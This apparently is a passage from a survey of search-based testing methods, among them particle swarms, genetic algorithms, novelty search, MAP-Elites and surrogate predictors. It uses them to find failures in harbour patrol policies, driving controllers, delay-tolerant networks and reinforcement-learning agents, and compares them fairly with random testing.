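K = 2 ÷ |2 − φ − √(φ² − 4φ)|,

where φ = c₁ + c₂ and must exceed 4. If c₁ and c₂ are both 2.05, K is about 0.73. Multiplying out the brackets gives an inertia weight of 0.73 and pulls of about 1.5, which are almost the values in the harbour example. With such values, a particle overshoots at first, but its swings tend to shrink as long as p and g stay where they are.

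The choice of group also affects how widely the swarm searches. If the group is the whole swarm, one good attack immediately attracts every particle. If each particle follows only a few neighbours, a good attack attracts the others more slowly, so the swarm has longer to explore elsewhere.

### Why numbers suit a swarm and action types do not

The update rule relies on differences such as p − x. These make sense for a departure time because minute 18 is between minutes 16 and 20, and leaving at any of these times will often have a similar effect. The swarm can also adjust the time, heading and speed of every action in one step, whereas the corner-kick test needed a separate population for the values of a single action.

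*Model Checking Cyber-Physical Systems using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2017) used a swarm to find a bug in the controller of a small ground rover called Quickbot. Each of four independent runs found a case where the controller broke its requirements. The rover drove among fixed obstacles, and the paper proposes letting the swarm move the obstacles as well, which would only add more numbers to each particle's position.

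The program should measure the difference between two boat headings the short way round the compass. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees are both roughly north and only 20 degrees apart, but plain subtraction gives 340. A swarm that used 340 would try southerly headings as it moved from one to the other.

Action types cause more serious trouble. Suppose 1 means "turn", 2 means "wait" and 3 means "speed up". Waiting is then halfway between turning and speeding up, but only because the tester numbered the actions in that order. The type also determines what the other coordinates do. If the best plan has a turn to 40 degrees where the current plan has a wait, moving the stored heading towards 40 has no effect until the wait becomes a turn.

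The simplest remedy is to let the type coordinate take any value between 0.5 and 3.5 and round it to the nearest whole number. The update rule then works unchanged, but the order of the types is still arbitrary. Small moves also have no effect until the value crosses a rounding threshold and the action changes.

Giving each action type its own coordinate removes the order among the types. The program carries out whichever type has the highest value, so an action can change from "turn" to "speed up" without passing through "wait". This makes the search space larger. With three types, the harbour plan grows from 24 coordinates to 36. Another version treats the values as probabilities and draws the type at random, so the same position can produce different plans.

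A tester can also redefine how particles move. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (2016) describes a swarm in which each particle is a way of dividing agents into groups. A particle moves by joining two groups, splitting one or exchanging members, either at random or to become more like a good division that it or its neighbours have found. If the current groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the best known are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, exchanging agents 2 and 3 produces the best known division. For an attack plan, a particle could copy some of the action types from the best plan and apply the ordinary update rule to the numbers. This copying closely resembles crossover in genetic algorithms.

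### The harbour tests

Flanagan, Thornton and Denzinger (2009), in *Testing harbour patrol and interception policies using particle-swarm-based learning of cooperative behavior*, used a particle swarm to test agents in simulations of two Canadian harbours. The agents followed policies for patrolling the harbour and intercepting intruders. The swarm controlled a group of attackers that had to cooperate, and their plans consisted of high-level actions with parameters. The swarm found problems in the policies. This shows that a swarm can produce coordinated attacks, but not that a genetic algorithm would have done worse.

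The search ranked several measures of an attack's quality by priority. This ranking suits a swarm because the update rule needs a single best position, g. Pareto comparison often leaves several attacks unbeaten. Alvarez-Benitez, Everson and Fieldsend (2004), in *A MOPSO Algorithm Based Exclusively on Pareto Dominance Concepts*, point out that it is then unclear which of these should guide the other particles. Their solution is to keep all the unbeaten positions in an archive and select guides from it.

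A priority order uses later measures only to break ties, so it needs neither weights nor common units. But the result depends heavily on the order. Suppose that none of these three attacks reached the pier:

| Attack | Closest distance to the pier | Time hidden from the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| K | 300 m | 4 minutes |
| L | 800 m | 15 minutes |
| M | 310 m | 12 minutes |

If attacks are ranked by distance first, K comes top, and the time spent hidden hardly matters because exact ties in distance are rare. Ranking by time hidden first puts L on top, but the swarm may then learn to keep its boats out of sight far from the pier. A compromise is to count distances in bands of 100 metres. K and M then tie on distance, and M ranks higher because it stayed hidden for longer. M may well be the best attack to build on, since it came almost as close as K and the patrol had less time to react.

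Thornton, Flanagan and Denzinger (2010), in *Creating and Evaluating Goal Ordering Structures*, studied this problem in the harbour tests by adding a new measure at different places in an existing order. The measure's position could greatly improve or worsen the results. The effects mostly matched what one would expect from the placement, so testers can rely on intuition to some extent, but not completely.

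They compared the original order with four variants, and the search found a successful attack with each of the five, so a badly placed measure did not always prevent success. In one successful attack, an attacker crashed along the way. Another attack made two of the defenders collide, a coordination failure that a test with a single patrol boat could not reveal.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating goal ordering structures for testing harbour security policies*, Thornton, Flanagan and colleagues (2011) added knowledge about the likely properties of a successful attack. This improved the search when the knowledge was in the right place in the goal order. As with macro actions, such knowledge steers the search towards attacks the tester already had in mind. The Calgary group also tested camera surveillance. In *Evaluation of Complex Surveillance Systems for Emergent Vulnerability*, Thornton, Cohen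 and colleagues (2010) found two weaknesses in simulation and reproduced one on physical equipment.

### Swarms against genetic algorithms

Direct comparisons do not show that either method is better in general. Brown's comparison favoured the genetic algorithm. Its target was an intrusion detector, a program that watches a computer network for attacks. The detector had 400 rules and worked somewhat like an immune system. Each candidate was a packet described by six numbers: four for an internet address, one for a port and one for the direction of travel. A packet scored higher the more rules it evaded, and one that evaded all of them counted as a hole.

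Brown ran a genetic algorithm and 12 versions of a swarm ten times each, with a target of 300 holes per run. The table gives the averages for the genetic algorithm and four of the swarms, including the best and the worst.

| Search | Holes found | Repeats | Distinct holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 300.0 | 4.9 | 295.1 |
| Best swarm: whole swarm as group, with constriction | 297.1 | 16.7 | 280.4 |
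| The same without constriction | 300.0 | 62.4 | 237.6 |
| Worst swarm: neighbours as group, with constriction | 129.7 | 1.0 | 128.7 |
| The same without constriction | 271.7 | 8.4 | 263.3 |

The genetic algorithm found only about 5% more distinct holes than the best swarm, even though the swarm had 12 chances to do well. The swarms differed far more from each other. Constriction raised the number of distinct holes by 43 for one version and lowered it by 135 for another, so a comparison with just one swarm could have been very misleading. But a single packet is a much simpler attack than a timed plan for several agents, and nearly all the searches came close to the target of 300, which makes it hard to tell the better ones apart.

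In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) set a task that should suit a swarm better. They tested a simulated driving agent that uses a neural network to keep its lane. There were no attack agents, so the swarm searched for difficult roads instead. Each road was a smooth curve through a set of control points, whose coordinates formed the particle's position. Fitness was half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre, and the search minimised it.

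In the first setting, each search ran for five hours, and a failure required more than 95% of the car's area to be outside the lane. In the second, each search ran for two hours, the threshold was 85%, and the car had a speed limit of 70 km/h. The number of failures did not differ significantly between the swarm and the genetic algorithm in either setting (p = 0.55 and 1.0, with significance set at p < 0.05). The variety of failures did not differ significantly either.

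This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The five-hour setting had only five runs per method, so there were 25 pairs of a swarm run and a genetic run. For the difference to be significant, one method would have had to do better in about 23 of these pairs, and the genetic algorithm did better in 16. Both methods also started from the same collection of promising roads, some of them from an earlier five-hour search, which may have hidden differences in how well they explore.

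The genetic algorithm and the swarm may both have performed below their best. Crossover did little for the genetic algorithm because most of the roads it produced were invalid or much like their parents. The swarm used w = 0.8 and c₁ = c₂ = 2. With these values and no speed limit, a particle's swings tend to grow even if p and g stay fixed. The swarm generated more roads than any other method, averaging over 650 in five hours, but about as many valid roads as the others.

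In the five-hour setting, an evolution strategy did better than both the swarm and the genetic algorithm. Evolution strategies are related to genetic algorithms, and this one made 30 new roads per round, then chose which to keep from those and the 70 existing ones. The worst of its five runs found more failures than the best run of either other method. In the two-hour setting, the other two did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

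*Automated Unit Test Case Generation* reports that several researchers rated swarms above genetic algorithms for testing ordinary code. Many inputs in such tests are numbers, so the finding may not apply to plans made up of separate actions.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) compared its own method with a genetic algorithm and random testing, but not with a particle swarm. The genetic algorithm and random testing got 11,000 tests each, and both found a smaller share of the dangerous scenarios than the paper's method, which searches near good scenarios and adjusts its search moves as it runs. A swarm is not an obvious choice for attacking language-model agents, because the attack is text and has no natural coordinates. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for attack prompts with an evolutionary method that keeps an archive of varied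 attacks.

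## How can the search find several different failures?

A search that has found one weakness tends to keep finding it. Once a decoy attack succeeds in the harbour, the same attack with a turn made one minute later will probably succeed too, and both score better than a half-finished attack of another kind. Decoy attacks soon fill the population, and other weaknesses stay hidden. A developer can repair the first weakness and search again, but this is slow if there are many weaknesses, and an outside tester may have no way to change the software.

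Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *DreamTest*, which looked for roads on which a simulated self-driving car would leave the track. A machine-learning model predicted which roads would cause a failure, and a genetic algorithm evolved roads with higher predictions, starting from ones where the car had failed during its training. Of the 50 roads the algorithm proposed per run, an average of 36.8 caused a failure, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of roads in the training records. The other 3.8 fell into only 1.1 groups of similar behaviour. When the program instead ranked 3,000 fresh roads by the same predictions and tested the top 50, it found an average of 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. With a simulated humanoid robot, however, genetic search found as many new failures as ranking did.

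### Penalising attacks that resemble known ones

The penalty that *Focusing Learning-Based Testing Away from Known Weaknesses* added to tests of wireless farm networks is an extra term in the fitness, based on how similar a new attack is to known attacks that revealed a weakness. If low scores are good, the simplest formula of this kind is

score = usual score + w × similarity,

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the tester already knows the decoy attack. The usual score is the number of steps for an attack that reaches the pier, and the closest distance in metres for any other:

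| Plan | Usual score | Similarity | Score if w = 100 | Score if w = 1,000 | Score if w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy attack with a later turn | 24 | 0.9 | 114 | 924 | 9,024 |
| B follows the ferry in and gets caught | 400 | 0.1 | 410 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Both intruders stay far out | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With a weight of 100, the search keeps refining the decoy. With 1,000, it switches to the ferry plan, which has not succeeded yet but may lead to a new weakness. With 10,000, it favors a plan that does nothing, because even a slight resemblance to the decoy is penalized more than a failed attack.

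Choosing the measure of similarity takes as much care as choosing the weight. If a program compares two lists of actions position by position, delaying a whole attack by one minute can make it look like a new attack.

In the tests on farm networks, the search found attacks that differed substantially from those it had to avoid. The penalty therefore steers the search, although two substantially different attacks can still exploit the same weakness. The penalty is also useful when developers know about a weakness but have not fixed it yet.

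### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards only new behaviour, regardless of how close a run comes to failure. The tester describes each run by a few numbers, and the program stores them in an archive. The novelty of a new run is its average distance from the most similar runs in the archive.

Suppose the program describes each run by the minute when the patrol boat first gives chase, and the archive contains the values 4, 5, 6 and 20. If novelty is the average distance to the three nearest values, a run with a chase at minute 7 has a novelty of (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2. A run with a chase at minute 14 has a novelty of (6 + 8 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.7, so the search builds on the second run.

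In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues considered novelty search promising for tests that only record whether a run passes or fails, not how close it came to failing. Novelty search can also keep the early steps of a decoy attack, which change the patrol boat's behaviour before they bring anyone closer to the pier. However, it may spend its budget on behaviour that is new but harmless. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses a similar archive for language models.

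### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of attacks that differ from each other and are each good of their kind. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *DEI* (2026), a paper on this type of search, credits to Mouret and Clune in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a few features that describe an attack or the behaviour it causes.
2. The tester divides each feature into ranges, which together form a grid of cells.
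3. The program runs some random attacks and places each in the cell that matches its features.
4. The program picks an attack from the grid, mutates it and runs the result.
5. If the matching cell is empty, or holds an attack with a worse score, the new attack goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has used up the search budget.

In the harbour, the features could be the number of intruders and the minute at which the last one sets off. The score is the closest distance to the pier, so low is good. After some runs, the grid might look like this:

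| | Minutes 0 to 9 | Minutes 10 to 19 | Minutes 20 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intruder | 900 m | 850 m | empty |
| Two intruders | 300 m | 0 m (decoy) | 600 m |
| Three intruders | 250 m | empty | empty |

The search then tries three mutations:

- It makes the decoy turn one minute later. The attack still reaches the pier, but its cell already holds an equally good one, so the program discards it.
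- It adds a third intruder to the decoy attack, setting off at minute 15. The patrol boat notices and stops the nearest intruder 400 metres out. The program keeps this plan because its cell is empty.
- It delays the lone intruder's departure from minute 12 to minute 23. The intruder gets within 200 metres, and the program keeps this plan too.

A later mutation moves the lone intruder's departure to minute 24. The intruder now reaches the pier because the patrol boat has gone to refuel, and the new plan replaces the 200-metre plan. This weakness is unrelated to decoys. A genetic algorithm with a population full of successful decoy attacks would probably have dropped the 200-metre plan before it could mutate into the successful one.

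*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) uses a form of MAP-Elites to find varied situations that expose the weaknesses of a trained team in a simulated football game.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the archive in novelty search grows without a fixed structure, while MAP-Elites uses a fixed grid. This grid can become very large, since with ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and five give 100,000. A budget of 200 runs, as in the StarCraft test, could fill at most 200 cells. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), which tests the controller of a walking robot, notes that such algorithms often need a lot of computation.

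The choice of features matters too. The number of intruders and their departure times describe the plan, not the patrol boat's reaction to it. If the decoy trick works with two or three intruders at any time, it can fill six cells, and the grid will look varied although it contains a single weakness. Mazouni and colleagues therefore used features of the tested agent's behaviour, and tried four pairs of them on a simulated walking robot. Novelty search found up to 90% more failures than random testing with one pair, but about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was steadier and found at least 11.5% more than random testing with every pair.

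### Counting distinct failures

Suppose the search returns five successful attacks on the harbour, and an engineer traces each to a fault in the patrol boat's software:

| Attack | What the intruders do | Patrol boat's position at the end | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lures the patrol boat east, and B lands | East | Always chases the nearest boat |
| 2 | The same, but A turns a minute later | East | Always chases the nearest boat |
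| 3 | A lures the patrol boat west, and B lands | West | Always chases the nearest boat |
| 4 | B comes in close behind the ferry | At its mooring | Loses track of boats near the ferry |
| 5 | B shows itself in the east, then slips behind the ferry | East | Loses track of boats near the ferry |

The five different attacks lead to three different final states but exploit only two faults. Grouping the attacks by final state wrongly separates attacks 1 and 3, which have the same cause, and wrongly puts attack 5 with attacks 1 and 2, even though its cause is different from theirs.

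Developers mostly want to know how many faults there are, but faults are the hardest to count automatically. One approach is to repair a fault and replay every attack. If the repair stops the patrol boat from chasing decoys, attacks 1 to 3 should fail while 4 and 5 still work. A repair that only teaches the boat to ignore boats heading east would leave attack 3 working, showing that the repair was too narrow. The results are harder to interpret when an attack depends on two faults at once, since repairing either one stops it. The approach is also difficult with neural networks, where retraining to remove one fault can change other behaviour.

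Most studies therefore count groups of similar behaviour. Xu and colleagues recorded how far the car was from the centre of the road at each step, then used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the failures into k groups. The tester has to choose k, which can change which method looks best. For the ranking searches on the driving task, several older prediction models covered more groups than *DreamTest* when k was small, but fewer when k was large. Xu and colleagues therefore reported results for every k from 2 to 40, and they describe the groups as only a proxy for distinct faults.

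Counting different failing inputs gives a much higher total than counting failure patterns. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of automated driving, reduced about 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each system it tested.

Two reasonable measures of behaviour can also give conflicting results. Mazouni and colleagues tested a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, using up to 5,000 runs per search. They described each run by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground, and divided these values into a grid of 50 × 50 cells. MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search in 138% more. Yet the final states of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. They suggest that the craft touched down in many different places but often crashed into the same edge of the landscape. Whether these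 count as many failures or one depends on whether the fault lies in where the program chooses to land or in what it does after touching down.

### Diversity against plain optimisation

A tester can avoid choosing a weight for the similarity penalty by making difference from earlier attacks a separate goal in a Pareto search. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) compares this approach, on three simulated agents, with a genetic algorithm that maximised only the predicted chance of failure. The researchers ran each method 50 times and counted groups of similar behaviour. For an agent that parks a car, the Pareto search found fewer failures, with a median of 10 against 14.5, but they fell into seven groups instead of five. For a self-driving car, it found 5.5 groups against 3, although its results varied widely between runs. For a walking humanoid, both methods found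 only one group.

The driving test also shows the difference between varied tests and varied failures. Bartlett and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is higher when failures are spread more evenly across groups. The roads that caused failures were about equally varied for both methods, with an entropy of 57 for the Pareto search and 62 for the plain one. But the car's behaviour on those roads was much more varied with the Pareto search, at 72 against 34.

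Both methods started from failures in the training records, so some of their results may have been rediscoveries. Xu and colleagues later excluded exact copies on the parking task and found 5.7 new failures per run for the Pareto search, compared with 5.4 for a plain genetic algorithm with a similar prediction model. In parking, the Pareto search therefore seems to improve the variety of the failures more than their number.

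Three driving studies reach similar conclusions using different measures. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) counted types of collision over 1,600 search steps. Its two-stage method found 11 on average, while the earlier search tools MOSAT and AV-Fuzzer found 9 and 5. MOSAT found new types fastest at first but levelled off once it had found the common ones. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), a genetic algorithm covered little of the map and produced less varied scenarios than the paper's own method. *SimFusion* (2026) reports an average failure coverage of 94% but an average entropy of only 45%, so a search can find nearly every kind of failure and still produce some kinds far more often than others.

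Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. They tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The search used no attack agents and changed 25 numbers that set some colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Each method had 3,200 runs, four for each environment. Zhao and colleagues counted only environments in which the robot failed in one to three of the four runs, which left out those that might have been impossible.

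The plain optimiser was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The quality-diversity search also used CMA-ES, but rewarded each environment for its failure rate minus a threshold for its cell. This threshold acts as a similarity penalty that builds up gradually. Each time the search finds an environment whose failure rate exceeds the cell's threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. An environment with a failure rate of 0.75 therefore gets a reward of 0.75 in a fresh cell, 0.675 if the search has already found one such environment there, and 0.26 if it has found ten.

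Plain CMA-ES generally found about as many of these environments, but they clustered around a few configurations. The quality-diversity search found more varied ones for all three models, measured by the average difference between pictures of the scenes. It also found more of them for the most robust model. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the search could build on varied environments to reach unusual ones.

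They then retrained the models on their own successful runs in these environments, which gives some indication of whether the variety was useful. The table gives average success rates across the original tasks and three sets of difficult environments, one from each search method and one from random variation:

| Model | Before retraining | Retrained with plain CMA-ES | Retrained with quality-diversity search |
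|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 65% | 79% |
| π₀.₅ | 67% | 79% | 81% |

Variety helped OpenVLA-OFT most and π₀.₅ hardly at all. On the difficult environments that plain CMA-ES had found for π₀.₅, the model retrained with plain CMA-ES succeeded 69% of the time, against 58% for the one retrained with the more varied search. A narrow search can therefore be better when a developer wants to repair one known weakness thoroughly.

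## Does guided search find more failures than random testing?

Guided search usually finds more failures than random testing, but how many more depends on the task. Its advantage is largest when an attack has many parts and the fitness score shows which attacks are close to succeeding. The advantage shrinks when failures are common, and on some simple tasks random testing does just as well. Some published comparisons unfairly favour guided search, for example by giving it far more runs.

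### What makes a comparison fair

Random testing has a predictable yield. If 1% of random candidates cause a failure, 200 runs produce two failures on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 87%. If only one candidate in 100,000 causes a failure, the chance of finding one in 200 runs falls to 0.2%. A comparison should report how often random candidates cause failures, because this shows how much a guided search could improve on random testing.

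Guided search and random testing need the same budget of runs, including the first generation, repeated runs of the same candidate and any runs used to train a predictor. Counting only runs can still be misleading, because it ignores the time guided search takes to choose candidates. If choosing a candidate takes as long as running it, random testing can do twice as many runs in the same time, so the chosen candidates must fail twice as often for guided search to find as many failures.

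Luck affects both methods, so a study should run each one many times and compare typical results rather than the best ones. It should also count distinct failures, since fifty versions of the decoy attack reveal only one weakness in the patrol boat.

Both methods also need the same failure condition, and a mismatch can go unnoticed. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier comparison between random testing and MORLOT, which generates driving tests using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The published code had a setting that controlled how the program detected violations, but its instructions did not mention it at first. Random testing was meant to detect collisions and lane departures with the simulator's sensors, while MORLOT detected violations from the distances between objects. Part of any difference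 between the two methods could therefore have come from the detectors, so the replication ran random testing with both detection methods.

### Attackers in delay-tolerant networks

A delay-tolerant network passes messages between phones, cars and other moving devices that are rarely all connected at once. Each device stores a message until it meets another device that can carry it further. Anyone can join, so an attacker doesn't have to break in.

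In *Optimizing groups of colluding strong attackers in mobile urban communication networks*, Bucur, Iacca and colleagues (2016) tested a protocol called First Contact, in which a device hands its only copy of a message to the first device it meets. They simulated 150 pedestrians and 50 vehicles in central San Francisco and in Venice, and replaced up to 20 of them with attack agents. Each attacker either dropped every message it received or flooded the network with messages ten times the normal size, sent ten times as often. The search chose the number of attackers and each one's type of attack, means of travel and places to visit. It tried to minimize the percentage of ordinary messages that arrived, and broke ties in favor of longer delays.

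Bucur and colleagues tested two evolutionary algorithms, and both beat random groups of attackers in every setting. The one that evolved single attackers and groups side by side did better than the ordinary one. One evolved attacker halved the share of messages delivered, and 20 brought it close to zero.

However, the comparison with random testing favored the evolutionary search. Bucur and colleagues tried 150 random groups in each setting. They ran each evolutionary search five times. Each run created about 20 candidates per generation and stopped only after 50 generations without improvement, so the five runs produced at least roughly 5,000 candidates. The statistical test compared the 150 best results from those runs with all 150 random groups. The best 150 of 5,000 random groups would also beat an ordinary sample of 150.

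*Improved search methods for assessing Delay-Tolerant Networks vulnerability*, a follow-up by Bucur and Iacca, added a more demanding competitor, a greedy method that builds an attack from a simple rule instead of improving it step by step. The method simulates the network ten times without attackers to find the 100 places that pedestrians visit most and the 100 that vehicles visit most. It then sends every attacker to the busiest places for its means of travel. All the attackers in a group are of the same kind, so there are only four attacks to try: pedestrians or vehicles that either drop messages or flood the network.

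Every attack needed ten simulations because the movements involved chance. Their settings imply roughly these costs for each protocol, city and range of group sizes:

| Method | Attacks tried | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4 | 50 |
| Random | 150 | 1,500 |
| Evolutionary, five searches | 5,000 or more | 50,000 or more |

Despite its tiny budget, the greedy method beat the evolutionary algorithm on Epidemic, a protocol in which devices copy messages to others they meet. Two of the four greedy attacks did more damage in both cities than any attack the evolutionary algorithm found. Without attackers, more than 90% of messages arrived. A single flooding attacker could cut this to about 30%, and adding more made little difference.

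The results were mixed for Spray and Wait, which spreads five copies of a message and then waits for a carrier to meet the recipient. Greedy attacks worked well for small groups of attackers. For larger groups, the evolutionary algorithm did better by combining vehicles that dropped messages with pedestrians that flooded the network. The greedy method could not find this combination because it used only one kind of attacker at a time.

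The evolutionary algorithm could have produced the greedy attacks on Epidemic, because it could choose any places and any type of attacker. But Bucur and Iacca deliberately chose a general-purpose algorithm with no built-in information about networks, such as the fact that busy places matter, and thousands of trials did not fully make up for this. A tester could put the four greedy attacks into the first generation. The search would then match or improve on them, provided that it always kept its best candidate.

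Random testing can also make a system look safer than it is. Bucur and Iacca describe an earlier study in which half of the devices, chosen at random, had to be turned into attackers to halve deliveries under a protocol similar to First Contact. In their own test, one well-designed attacker was enough to halve deliveries. But only part of that difference comes from the search, because the earlier attackers had to follow the routes of the devices they replaced.

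### Controllers trained by trial and error

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no written rules for an engineer to check, so testing is very important. In many tests of such controllers, the search varies the starting conditions of a run, such as the position of a cart or the ground under a walking robot, rather than using attack agents. For a driving system, it can vary the route, the weather and where other vehicles start. It can also control other road users with timed actions, such as making the car in front brake after eight seconds.

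*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced a genetic algorithm called STARLA. Its candidates are whole runs, written as lists of situations and the actions the controller took in them. Crossover looks for two runs that pass through a similar situation and joins the start of one to the end of the other. Mutation slightly changes one situation, and the program then runs the controller from there. STARLA uses three fitness scores, all of which it tries to make as low as possible:

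- the total reward the controller earned during the run
- one minus the predicted probability of a failure
- the controller's certainty, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of its preferred action and its second choice.

The predicted probability comes from a machine-learning model. To make the prediction easier, STARLA groups situations that the controller values similarly. In Cart-Pole, a task where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the model was right 63% of the time with about 195,000 groups, 97% with about 1,000, and 77% with four. Groups that are too small rarely appear in more than one run, and groups that are too large hide differences the model needs to make its prediction.

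The study ran STARLA 20 times and random testing 20 times on each of two tasks. In Cart-Pole, a failure meant the cart moved too far from the centre. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, a failure meant the car crossed the left edge.

| Task | Runs | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, first generation free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
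| Cart-Pole, first generation counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, first generation free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, first generation counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but random testing already made the Cart-Pole controller fail in a third of its runs and the Mountain Car controller in 13%. Finding 578 more failures is of little use to a developer who already has 1,789. The study also counted failing runs rather than distinct failures.

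STARLA had another advantage over random testing. When the controller departed from a planned run, STARLA showed it the planned situation instead of the actual one, to steer it back. The study justifies this on the grounds that the two were usually similar and that real sensors are imperfect. But random testing showed the controller only the actual situation, so some of the failures STARLA found may have depended on false information.

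Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made a much broader comparison. They noted that earlier studies had often left out random testing altogether, or had used different settings and outdated versions of rival methods. They ran five guided methods and random testing under the same conditions on three tasks, and deliberately chose controllers that rarely failed:

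| Task | Numbers the search could change | Failure condition | Failure rate in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1 | Car does not reach the top within 200 steps | 1.1% |
| Two-legged robot | 15 | Robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| Driving in a simulated city | 63 | Car collides, or does not arrive within 200 steps | 7.2% |

Some situations may be impossible for any controller, so Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained controller succeeded in the same situation. This makes the counts more trustworthy, but it also excludes genuine failures that both controllers share.

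MDPFuzz, which uses a statistical model of earlier runs to choose promising tests and runs them quickly, found the most failures on all three tasks. Random testing remained competitive on the simpler tasks and did better than many of the guided methods. Guidance became more important as the tasks grew more complex. Methods that created new tests with a generative model needed far more attempts per distinct failure than methods that mutated old tests.

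Guided search does not seem to be worthwhile just because failures are rare. Failures were rarest in Mountain Car, yet random testing did well there, probably because the search could change only the car's starting position. Thousands of random positions along a single line leave few gaps. Driving had the highest failure rate, but the search could change 63 numbers, which combine in so many ways that random tests cover hardly any of the combinations.

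MDPFuzz found many failures, but they were less varied than those found by SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones. When Kang and colleagues retrained the controllers on the failures they had found, failures from methods designed for variety helped most. The method that finds the most failures is therefore not always the most useful to a developer.

### Replacing simulations with predictions

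A single simulation can take tens of seconds. A surrogate model is a fast predictor that estimates whether a candidate test will cause a failure, so the tester can simulate only the most promising candidates. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the predictor can learn from the thousands of runs already in the training log.

INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a neural network on the starting conditions and outcomes in that log. It then searches for conditions with a high predicted chance of failure, using either a genetic algorithm or a hill climber, which keeps making small improvements to one candidate. Bartlett and colleagues note that INDAGO's genetic algorithm found failures at a higher rate than random search and hill climbing in the original study.

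However, that genetic algorithm started from failures in the log, so part of its lead may have come from repeating them, as happened in the driving test by Xu and colleagues.

The log can also be out of date, because a controller keeps learning after a failure. Xu and colleagues ran the final parking controller on 4,547 of the logged parking layouts. It succeeded in 71 layouts where the log recorded a failure, which was more than half of the recorded failures, and failed in 20 where the log recorded a success. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A predictor trained on the log therefore learns from some outcomes that no longer hold for the final controller. STARLA reduces this problem by choosing later training runs more often. If the log contains 1,000 runs, the last is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as the first.

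INDAGO uses only the starting conditions and the outcome of each run. The method that Xu and colleagues developed, DreamTest, also learns from what happened in between. It starts with a proposed situation, predicts the controller's first action, predicts the result of that action, and continues step by step until the imagined run ends. This requires neither the simulator nor the controller itself. At each step, the model also estimates the chance that the run ends there and the chance that it has failed. The score of one imagined run is

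score = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ,

where eₜ is the probability that the run ends at step t, and fₜ is the predicted probability of failure if it does. A higher score means a more promising test. Suppose the run will end at step 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the failure predictions for those steps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The score is then 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.58. DreamTest imagines several runs for each situation and averages their scores.

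Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with earlier predictors on three tasks. They gave every method the same number of real simulations and counted only new failures. The table shows how far DreamTest was ahead of its strongest rival:

| Task | Accuracy in ranking failures above successes | New failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 97% higher | 29% more |
| Humanoid robot | 12% higher | 22% more |
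| Driving | 39% higher | 79% more |

Better predictions helped the search find more failures in all three tasks, but not in proportion to the gain in accuracy. In parking, the accuracy measure nearly doubled, but the search found only 29% more failures. The search algorithm also affects the results, because it determines which situations the model evaluates.

A tester can also use a predictor to choose which random tests to simulate. At a failure rate of 1.4%, 3,000 random parking layouts would include about 42 failures. Simulating 50 of them at random would find 0.7 failures on average, while a perfect predictor would rank all 42 in the top 50. Real predictors are much less accurate, but in the driving test, ranking 3,000 new roads with DreamTest worked better than evolving roads from old failures. This is the simplest guided method for a tester who already has a predictor, so a more elaborate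 search should have to outperform it to justify the added complexity.

These savings are greatest for developers who have kept the training log. An outside tester must first use part of the search budget on runs to train the predictor. The predictor can also be wrong, and a search for the highest predicted risk will tend to favor situations where it overestimates the risk, so the tester still has to confirm each predicted failure in the simulator.

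### Attackers that react during a run

Reinforcement learning can produce an attacker that reacts to each situation, unlike an evolved list of actions. Kang and colleagues describe ARTS, a method by Phan and others that turns a set proportion of a team's agents into such attackers, which then produce varied failures among the rest. Kang and colleagues also note that adversarial methods like this are usually slow, because many rely on information from inside the tested agents.

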